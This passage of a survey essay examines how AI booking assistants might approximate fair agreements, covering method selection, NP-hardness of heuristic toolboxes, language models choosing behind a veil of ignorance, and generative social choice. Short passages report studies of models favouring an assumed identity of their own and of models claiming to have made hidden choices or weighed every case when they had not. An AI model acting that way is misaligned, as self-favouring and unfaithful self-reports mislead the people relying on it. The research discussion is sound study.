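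The experiment shows that these models could switch methods when instructed to, and that switching used fewer tokens than simulating a negotiation every time. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would judge real cases. The instructions for simulated negotiation told the model to maximise mutual benefit and set aside its other moral assumptions, and answers were also graded by mutual benefit. A program that checked only whether everyone gained would probably have scored 100% without simulating anything. The cases also resembled one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the tested models, helped to write the stories, converted easy ones into hard ones and vice versa, and produced three versions of each, so the 240 cases come from a few dozen basic situations.

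The stories also supply facts that a real assistant would have to find out. The one about Chloe states that the thread isn't sensitive and that she wants the project to succeed. A real assistant might have to open the thread to confirm that it wasn't sensitive.

Levine and colleagues want stronger evidence that the extra effort causes the extra accuracy. They also acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of moral trade-offs and methods, and cases in the proportions that AI agents meet in practice. Those proportions can change which method is better. Half of the test cases were hard, and with that mix the hospital would average 20 by always simulating a bargain and 14 by always following the rule. With one unusual case in 20, always following the rule would be better.

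The models' instructions also included the assumption that a decision wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. But if AI assistants in every office reason about private archives as DeepSeek R1 did, employees will soon learn that a program can search their private archives whenever it predicts they would consent. Suppose each of 1,000 employees loses one unit of welfare a year as a result, and each of ten searches a year produces a total benefit of 50 units. Each search looks beneficial on its own, but together the ten produce a benefit of 500 units and a loss of 1,000. People bargaining over the rule might therefore forbid searches that they would accept one at a time.

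### Choosing a method can be hard too

An agent that applies the formula has to predict how good each method's result will be before it runs any of them. It can compare two methods by their expected products without knowing the ideal arrangement. In the hospital's unusual case, though, simulating a bargain is worthwhile because the product rises from 10 to 30, and the usual way to discover the 30 is to run the simulation. The decision-maker in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* had a similar problem, since choosing among programs also took thought.

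Levine and colleagues' instructions get around this problem by using two easily checked signs, how unusual a case is and how much is at stake. But these signs can mislead. For example, Patient 2 may ask for an earlier appointment so that he can get to work, which looks like the familiar case even if he would lose his job for being late again. The assistant would learn this only by asking about his circumstances, which is much of the work of simulating the bargain.

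Somebody also has to decide which signs the assistant should look for. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) studies a problem of this kind. It examines a theory in psychology that people reason well because they have a toolbox of simple decision rules, or heuristics, suited to their surroundings. In the paper's model, a toolbox contains heuristics and a selector that picks one for each situation. The selector and the heuristics all check yes/no facts in a fixed order and respond to the first one that fits. The environment is a list of situations, each with the facts that hold in it and the actions that would be satisfactory. A toolbox's score is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action.

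Using a finished toolbox is quick, but Rich and colleagues prove that finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a required score is NP-hard. This holds for any required score above zero. It also holds when a good enough toolbox is guaranteed to exist, and when there are only two possible actions, exactly one of which is right in each situation.

A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the hospital has six known kinds of unusual case and wants its assistant to detect them all with two yes/no questions. Question A detects kinds 1 to 4, B detects 1, 2 and 5, and C detects 3, 4 and 6. Question A detects the most, but a hospital that starts with A can't detect both 5 and 6 with its remaining question, so it needs to choose B and C instead. With hundreds of questions and kinds of case, no known method efficiently avoids this kind of mistake on every list. Rich and colleagues base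 their proof on a problem with the same structure, choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every other point is next to one of them.

Starting with a fixed set of methods, as Levine and colleagues do, doesn't avoid this difficulty. The problem is NP-hard even when each heuristic has one fixed action and only the selector needs designing. If the two actions are "follow the rule" and "simulate a bargain", this becomes the problem of selecting a method.

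A later paper, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), extends the result to minds that trade the quality of their decisions against the computation needed to make them. Producing such a mind is NP-hard. Producing one that always maximises expected utility is easy by comparison, because a short program could do it by searching every option, though it would take far too long to run. Resource-rationality therefore moves the difficulty from making decisions to designing the decision-maker.

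Psychologists sometimes explain how people perform an intractable task by saying that they use heuristics. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue that this explanation doesn't work and that theorists should revise their account of the task instead. Another possible defence is that people only behave as if they had done the calculation. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examine five versions of this claim and reject them all.

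An engineer can use a heuristic that works without claiming that it computes the ideal agreement, because she isn't explaining anybody's mind. But a hospital makes this claim if it tells Patient 1 that she would have agreed to the swap. The hospital knows only that the assistant followed a certain rule or ran a certain simulation, and it would have to defend that procedure to her. The ideal agreement can still serve as the standard for judging the procedure, but the hospital needs evidence of how close the procedure comes to it. The resource-rational formula doesn't provide a margin of error like the one random sampling gave Harsanyi's chooser.

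### Learned and rough selection

Defenders of resource-rational theories reply that an agent doesn't have to solve the selection problem again for every decision. Rich and colleagues report that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths suggest people use a heuristic to choose among heuristics, and that evolution has already found good decision mechanisms for most of our decisions. Training could find such mechanisms for an AI system. Levine and colleagues suggest that a model could learn which methods to select through reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that turn out well. It could also learn from examples in which people or other models reason well about which method to use.

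Learning doesn't remove the difficulty in general. The proofs by Rich and colleagues apply to any efficient process that would reliably find a good toolbox, whether by learning or natural selection. Under a widely accepted assumption, they also apply to random search. A process that improves a toolbox by small steps can get stuck, as the hospital would if it began with Question A and only added to it.

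But these results concern arbitrary environments, and a particular hospital's cases may be much easier. Rich and colleagues accept this, and want theorists to identify the features of an environment that make a good toolbox easy to find, instead of assuming that evolution or learning must have found one. The hospital's problem may also be small. If there are 20 possible questions and the assistant can ask five, a computer could test all 15,504 sets of five on past cases in seconds. The computer only has to do this once, and the assistant can then use the result for every booking.

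Selection can also be useful without being very accurate. Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of the hospital's unusual cases and mistakes 10% of the familiar ones for unusual. With one unusual case in 20, it averages about 18.8, compared with 18.5 for always following the rule and 19.3 for perfect selection. But if it mistook more than about 17% of the familiar cases for unusual, the hospital would do better to follow the rule every time. These figures leave out the resources needed for selection.

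The hospital can check whether its selector is good enough by taking 738 past cases at random, simulating a bargain in each without time pressure, and comparing the results with those of the method the assistant chose. This would show how often the assistant chose the worse method to within five percentage points, the same margin as for 738 participants choosing a principle. But only about 37 of the cases would be unusual, so the estimate of the share of unusual cases it missed could be wrong by about 22 points. The check also relies on the simulated bargain being correct, which only the real patients could confirm.

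A selector may also be hard to repair when conditions change. Levine and colleagues see an advantage of their approach in that a system can work out a new rule when the old one no longer fits. Rich and colleagues show that adapting a toolbox can be NP-hard even if the environment changes by just one event, situation or action at a time, because a small change in the environment can require rearranging the whole toolbox. For example, if the hospital started sending text messages, fewer patients would be out of reach, and asking whether the other patient had answered the phone might no longer identify the cases that need a simulated bargain. The hospital might then have to replace several questions at once. It could find out by repeating its test, which is manageable with 20 questions but might not be with thousands.

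### Bargainers who know who they are

Levine and colleagues describe an ideal agreement whose parties know their own values, interests and alternatives. They mention the veil of ignorance only in passing, as one more method a system might use to approximate the agreement. Rawls meant the veil to replace such bargaining, which he thought was both unfair and too complicated.

Suppose two clinics must divide ten hours of a nurse's time, and each hour is worth one unit to either clinic. If they fail to agree, an old contract gives Clinic 1 four hours and Clinic 2 none. When Clinic 1 gets *x* hours, the Nash product is (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 7. The ideal bargain therefore gives Clinic 1 seven hours and Clinic 2 three. A maximin chooser who doesn't know which clinic is his would give each five.

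Five hours each is a poor approximation of the bargain, because its Nash product is 5, while the seven-to-three division has the highest, 9. Rawls would object to the seven-to-three division because it rewards Clinic 1 for an advantage unrelated to how much either clinic needs the nurse. Levine and colleagues' conditions don't exclude that advantage, since Clinic 1 hasn't deceived or coerced anybody. More computing power would not settle this disagreement, because it would only bring the system closer to the seven-to-three division.

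A designer who prefers the veiled choice as the ideal can still approximate it with less effort, but could replace the Nash product with the utility of the worst-off person as the measure. Levine and colleagues hope their work will be useful to people with other ideals, and list some alternatives to mutual benefit, such as the solution that nobody could reasonably reject. In the hospital's example, the new measure wouldn't change which arrangement is better in either case. In the familiar case, the worse-off patient gets 4 if the bookings are kept and 3 after a swap. In the unusual case, a swap raises the lower gain from 2 to 3.

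It could change the argument for rough selection, though, because that argument depends on averaging over cases, which a strict maximin chooser would not do. Some patient gains only 2 if the assistant always follows the rule, and the same is true if it uses a selector that misses one unusual case in five, or even one in a thousand. Always simulating a bargain raises the minimum gain to 3. So the chooser would want the assistant to simulate every time if the hospital had the resources, and would see no benefit in a selector that made even rare mistakes.

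The two ideals also require different information. To simulate a bargain between two patients, the assistant needs to know about their health, jobs and families, which some patients may not want to share. A chooser behind the veil needs only a list of positions and how someone in each would fare. But a simulated bargain is a prediction about particular people, and the hospital can test it by asking Patient 1, once she answers the phone, whether she would have agreed to the swap. Her answer can't show what she would have chosen without knowing which patient she was.

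## Language models as choosers and as a source of candidate principles

Language models can simulate a bargain between two patients who know their own interests. A hospital could also ask a model to weigh the positions and situations from behind the veil and choose a charter. Or it could leave the choice to people and have a model write candidate principles for them, since nobody can list every principle worth considering.

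### A view from everywhere

Rawls makes the parties impartial by taking away their knowledge of who they are. In *Justice After Identity*, a draft posted on 6 October, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might instead become impartial by combining the standpoints of very many kinds of people. A model has no class, gender or nationality, but it has learned from text about people who do. Neuman calls this combined standpoint a "view from everywhere".

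He offers this as a hypothesis. According to the abstract, the paper includes data comparing people with base models, which have only learned to predict text, and with models that developers have trained further. The posted text offers rival explanations and a design for testing them, but it names no models and reports no results.

Combining standpoints is closer to Harsanyi's method than to Rawls's, but Harsanyi gives each of *n* people a weight of 1/*n*, whereas the weight a model gives each person depends on its training text. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients don't use the internet and write a thousandth of the text about hospitals. A model that averaged over the text would give them a hundredth of their proper weight. Neuman makes the more general point that literate, affluent and well-connected people produce more documents, and that outsiders often write the descriptions of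 marginalised groups. A larger collection of text would not correct this if it had the same bias. A view from everywhere also includes the views of bigots, which Rawls's veil keeps out, and Neuman thinks there is no neutral way to decide how much those views should count.

Suppose a model recommends reserving some appointments for patients who can't book online. Neuman lists four mechanisms that could produce this recommendation. The model might reason as Rawls's parties do, ignoring identities and protecting the least advantaged. It might produce a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text. It might repeat the norms of the educated, English-speaking institutions that produced much of that text. Or its later training might have rewarded language about fairness and inclusion. The wording could be identical in all four cases.

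Neuman therefore proposes to test how the model's choices change across conditions. In one condition, the researcher gives the model no identity. In others, the researcher tells it that it is rich or poor, or an employer or a worker. In the veil condition, the researcher tells it only that it does not know which position it will occupy. Further versions specify an equal chance of being each person or weight the chances by population, because a chooser who maximises expected utility may then depart from Rawls's priority for the worst off.

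Using invented groups would help separate a model's reasoning from its memory. Neuman suggests describing the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a population, an income, a state of health and an exposure to risk. If replacing only the invented names with familiar ones changes the decision, the model is responding to associations with the names. A researcher could also make a historically dominant group the poorest and see which group the model protects. Comparing a base model with later versions of it would help show whether the pretraining text or the later training produced the result.

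A model that always divides goods equally could pass some of these tests without weighing anything, because it will give the same answer whatever identity it receives. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models tended to split the sum equally in dictator games, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum with another. The models were more generous than people usually are even though they had the deciding role, so an equal split behind a veil would not show that the veil had any effect. The experiment needs a condition without a veil, as in the harvesting game with human participants, and payoffs for which an equal split, maximin and the highest average are different choices.

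Models also sometimes behave as if they had an identity. In an experiment reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were Anthropic's Claude. The more confident the models were in this false identity, the more strongly they preferred Claude. Such a preference could matter if a charter had to settle, for instance, whether a receptionist may overrule the booking assistant. Neuman expects conflicts of interest to become more serious as models acquire memory, long-term goals and roles in organisations. The veil would then also have to hide whether the chooser will be human or artificial.

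### Models in the students' places

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil-of-ignorance experiment on distributing income, with AI agents in place of the groups of students. The agents ranked four principles, practised applying them, discussed them in turn for a limited number of rounds, and voted by secret ballot.

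The main comparison used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Deck and colleagues then tried three Chinese models and three other American ones, and separately varied the language of the agents' instructions. The table shows how many groups agreed on each principle.

| Groups | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited income gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
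| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini models, main comparison | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Other American models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents using English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents using Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents using Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

An average with a floor was the most common choice in every row, but the model made a large difference. None of the 33 Gemini groups in the main comparison chose the maximin principle (the highest minimum), while 14 of the 33 Chinese groups did. Groups using Spanish failed to agree almost four times as often as groups using English. A hospital could therefore get a different principle by changing its supplier or language, and Rawls's account of the parties gives it no reason to prefer one supplier to another.

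The number of groups also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 34 student groups contained 170 people with different lives, whereas the 33 groups in the main comparison came from three models. Running more groups with the same models would show how much their answers vary, but not what a wider range of choosers would want.

The original result may also have been in the models' training data. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) notes that most well-known economics papers almost certainly are. Yet when it repeated a classic experiment, models without an assigned personality chose quite differently from the human participants. So a model does not necessarily copy a published result, but when its answer matches one, researchers can't assume that it reached that answer independently.

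The veil in this experiment was thin. It hid the agents' income class but not their supposed occupation, since Deck and colleagues told them to behave like college students. No agents chose with full knowledge of their class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the veil changed anything. The agents also could not propose new principles, partly because this would have made the set of options much larger. People had already reduced the options to four before the models discussed them.

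Other experiments on how models divide goods often use no veil. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that earlier studies cast the model as a third-party planner, while its own experiment puts the model in the first-person role of a recipient. Neither role can substitute for the veil, because a planner receives no share and a recipient is told which share is its own.

### What a single answer can cover

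A model that recommends a charter within seconds can't have evaluated every entry in the hospital's full table. As a rough rule, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads a 1,000-token question and writes a 1,000-token answer therefore performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. The table had 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> entries, about 280 times as many, and evaluating each entry would take far more than one operation.

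The model must therefore skip nearly all the situations. Skipping can be justified, as it was for the method that finds the shortest route, which skipped billions of possibilities but came with a proof that none of them could be better. There is no such proof for a model's answer, which may depend on a real regularity, such as a staff shortage lengthening every queue, or only on what people usually write about waiting lists.

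Asking the model whether it considered everyone would not show whether it did. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same state, yet the model's later answers ranged over all ten options, so it had made no choice that it could later report. When the researchers instead wrote a particular choice into the transcript, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Similarly, if a model says "I have weighed every patient's position", a hospital can't infer that it did.

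A better test would include a rare disaster. The researcher could describe two charters and ten yes/no circumstances, then add to one charter a rule that erases an urgent patient's booking when three particular circumstances occur together. Ten circumstances make only 1,024 situations, so a computer can check them all to find the correct maximin choice. If the added rule makes that charter's worst outcome worse than the other's, a model told to use maximin should switch to the other charter, then switch back when the researcher removes the rule.

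The researcher would repeat this with different combinations, invented names and more circumstances. Thirty circumstances contain 4,060 possible triples, but a computer doing a billion evaluations a second could still find the correct answer for two charters and 100 positions in under four minutes. If the model's accuracy fell as the number of circumstances grew, the researcher would know roughly how large a problem it could handle. If the model kept recommending the charter with the kinder wording, it would be ignoring the situations that decide the choice.

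A model can also write out its evaluations before it answers. The hospital can then see which situations the model has described and point out any it left out. But the written reasons may not have determined the answer, so the planted disaster would still be a useful test.

### Five queries for an unlimited set of statements

A chooser can only select a principle that somebody has put forward. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to produce candidates from what people write. Social choice theory studies ways to combine individual preferences, usually over a fixed list of options, into a collective decision. Fish and colleagues instead allow any relevant statement and aim to produce a short list, or slate, that represents the participants.

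They give the program access to people's preferences through two kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how highly a person would rate a statement, including one that nobody has written before. A generative query takes a group of people *S* and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) is person *i*'s rating of statement *a*, and *U* is the set of all possible statements, the query finds the *a* that achieves

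max<sub>*a* ∈ *U*</sub> [the *r*-th highest of the ratings *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) for *i* in *S*].

If the group has 20 people and *r* is 20, the 20th-highest rating is the lowest, so the query applies maximin to every possible statement. If *r* is 1, it finds a statement that pleases one person as much as possible, even if the other 19 dislike it.

Suppose the hospital wants five statements from 100 patients. The program first requests the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest. It adds this statement to the slate, uses discriminative queries to find the 20 patients who like it most, and sets them aside. It repeats the procedure with the remaining patients until the slate has five statements. This takes five generative queries and at most 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 300 discriminative ones, regardless of how many statements are possible.

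If the answers are exact, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. In the hospital's case, the program matches each statement with 20 patients. The condition means that no group of 20 or more patients would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rates their own matched statement below that level.

To prove this, suppose such a group exists and all its members would rate a statement about home visits at least 5 out of 6. At the start of the first round in which the program set aside a member, the whole group was still present, so the home-visits statement had a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The query returned the statement with the best 20th-highest rating, so that statement's 20th-highest rating was also at least 5. Everyone set aside in that round, including the group member, therefore rated their matched statement at least 5, which contradicts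 the assumption that every member rated theirs lower.

Five queries can still take a lot of work, because each generative query searches through every possible statement. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this search exactly in practice. Their theorem treats the query as an oracle that answers in one step. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that in an actual system, a generative query takes many calls to a language model.

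The model also has to process information about every person in the group, but it can take in only a limited amount at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers at most an eighth of *n* people, no program can guarantee a representative slate of *k* statements with fewer than (2/*k*)e<sup>*n*/(12*k*)</sup> generative queries. For five statements, this minimum is about 8,800 queries with 600 people and 194 million with 1,200.

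Those cases involve an enormous number of statements that each appeal to one small set of people and nobody else. Fish and colleagues think real opinions have more structure. They measure it by the VC dimension, *d*, the size of the largest set of people for whom any subset could have a statement that appeals to exactly that subset. If *d* is finite, the program can show the model a random sample of people in each round. The sample size needed for a failure probability of *δ* is at most a constant times

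*k*<sup>4</sup> × (*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)),

which doesn't depend on the size of the population.

In one of the paper's examples, people and statements are points in a space with three dimensions, such as socially conservative to liberal, and people prefer statements closer to them, which makes *d* equal to 4. With five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives a sample of about 12,000 people times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Unless that constant is small, sampling is more useful for a country than for a hospital with 1,200 patients. The views of 12,000 people would also exceed the 128,000 tokens that OpenAI's GPT-4o can read at once, since each person's views can take hundreds of tokens. The theorem shows that the size of the problem doesn't have to grow with the population, but it doesn't show that current models can solve the problem with a guarantee.

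### How accurate the queries are

Fish and colleagues first tried the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They collected opinions from 100 US residents and produced five statements, which included concerns about privacy, user control and truthfulness. In a second sample of 100 people, 75 said one of the statements captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

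A later revision describes an August 2024 pilot on abortion that used GPT-4o. Another 100 people rated the statements from 0 to 6, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4o all the original answers and had it write five statements in a single call. For those statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The average rating was 5.31 for the elaborate procedure and 5.15 for the single call, so the procedure did only slightly better by this measure.

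Fish and colleagues also looked for groups whose members all rated the same statement from the other slate at or above some level and their own matched statement below it. A violation requires a group of at least 20, and the largest they found had five members for Fish and colleagues' slate and nine for the single-call slate. But this check covered only ten statements, whereas the theorem concerns all possible ones.

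Other comparisons suggest that the two approaches have different strengths. *Habermolt* (2026) compares ten ways for AI agents to reach a common statement on people's behalf. A method in which the agents ranked one another's statements scored highest on representativeness, and a single call that asked for something specific scored highest on how easily people could act on the result. The scores came from two other language models, so the comparison doesn't establish what the people would have preferred.

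The theorem assumes that both kinds of query return exact answers. In tests on the abortion data, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o also had trouble identifying which people might agree with one another, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering algorithm for that step and had the model write a statement for each cluster. They evaluated these statements mainly with predicted ratings, because the original participants never saw them.

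If the model overlooks a statement that 20 patients would welcome, the slate may leave all 20 poorly represented. Fish and colleagues recommend a policy of "trust, but verify" when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. This protection doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but it doesn't cover statements that nobody wrote. With 100 patients and 105 statements, the vote would require 10,500 ratings. A computer can check these in a moment for a given matching, but many patients would not want to read 105 statements.

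Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the method to statements of different lengths in a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025). Their program approximates the generative query by collecting several candidate statements and keeping the one with the most supporters. Adding more candidates does not invalidate the theorems.

### From a slate to a single rule

A slate of statements that represents public opinion may be useless as a set of rules. In the abortion pilot, three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one combined discomfort with abortion with support for its legality in cases of special hardship. The slate describes a divided public fairly well, but a hospital couldn't follow all five statements.

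*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) searches instead for one statement that is best for the worst-off participant. It builds the statement token by token, using a model of each participant's views, and looks only a limited distance ahead or keeps only a few promising drafts. It gives a fairness guarantee for lotteries over statements but not for a single statement. As with the Santa Claus problem, a lottery is easier to handle than a single outcome.

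Proportional vetoes let a group rule out a share of the possible statements that depends on its share of the voters. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that random sampling can find statements that come close to surviving all such vetoes. Statements written by a language model also did well, but they did much worse when the model was not properly tuned to the population.

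The voters in that experiment were personas whose preferences ChatGPT generated, and personas can be more orderly than people. In *Personas Are Not People* (2026), ratings stayed close to 2, 3 and 4 for simulated people described as distrustful, neutral and trusting, whatever the theme. Adding one sentence reversed five of the six effects the study estimated for combinations of factors. A hospital should therefore be wary of testing a charter only on simulated patients.

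### Public votes on a constitution

In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, published the results of a different procedure. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller account the following June. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, that a model uses to supervise its own training.

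According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers used a voting system to collect public suggestions about how AI should behave. They selected suggestions by vote, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on them. The participants therefore had to consider only one another's suggestions, not every possible principle. Unlike in generative social choice, the language model did not search for new ones, and Huang and colleagues had to decide how to merge and word the suggestions.

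*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the resulting model at least as good as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Suppose 70 of the hospital's 100 patients want all booking to be online and 30 need to book in person. If majority support is enough, the 70 can determine every principle. Suppose also that the 30 would all rate a statement about booking in person at 5 or more out of 6. Generative social choice with exact queries could match at most 19 of them with statements they rate below 5, since 20 would be a violation. At least 11 would therefore get a statement they rate at 5 or more. But this would only put their statement on the slate, and the hospital would still have to choose between it and the majority's.

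Collective Constitutional AI offers no comparable theorem. The public can inspect the constitution, which is an advantage over training on thousands of unexplained ratings. But a fair constitution also has to affect what the model does. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows each principle.

Neither public procedure uses a veil, so participants know their own circumstances and can favour principles that suit them. Any fairness has to come from who takes part and how the procedure counts their views. Simulated participants would not be enough. Neuman argues that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, because people have political standing as well as opinions.

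Representation also differs from maximin in how it protects small groups. If five of the hospital's 100 patients have a rare illness, they aren't entitled to a statement on a slate of five, because only groups of 20 or more are. They would be entitled to one on a slate of 20, but the hospital would then have a longer list to choose from. A maximin chooser would consider even a single patient with the illness.

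The hospital could use both methods. Patients and a model would propose a slate of principles, and a chooser behind a veil would select from it. By the earlier sampling formula, comparing five principles by their averages would take 1,060 draws per principle. But the chooser could not select a principle that protected the five patients if the slate did not contain one.
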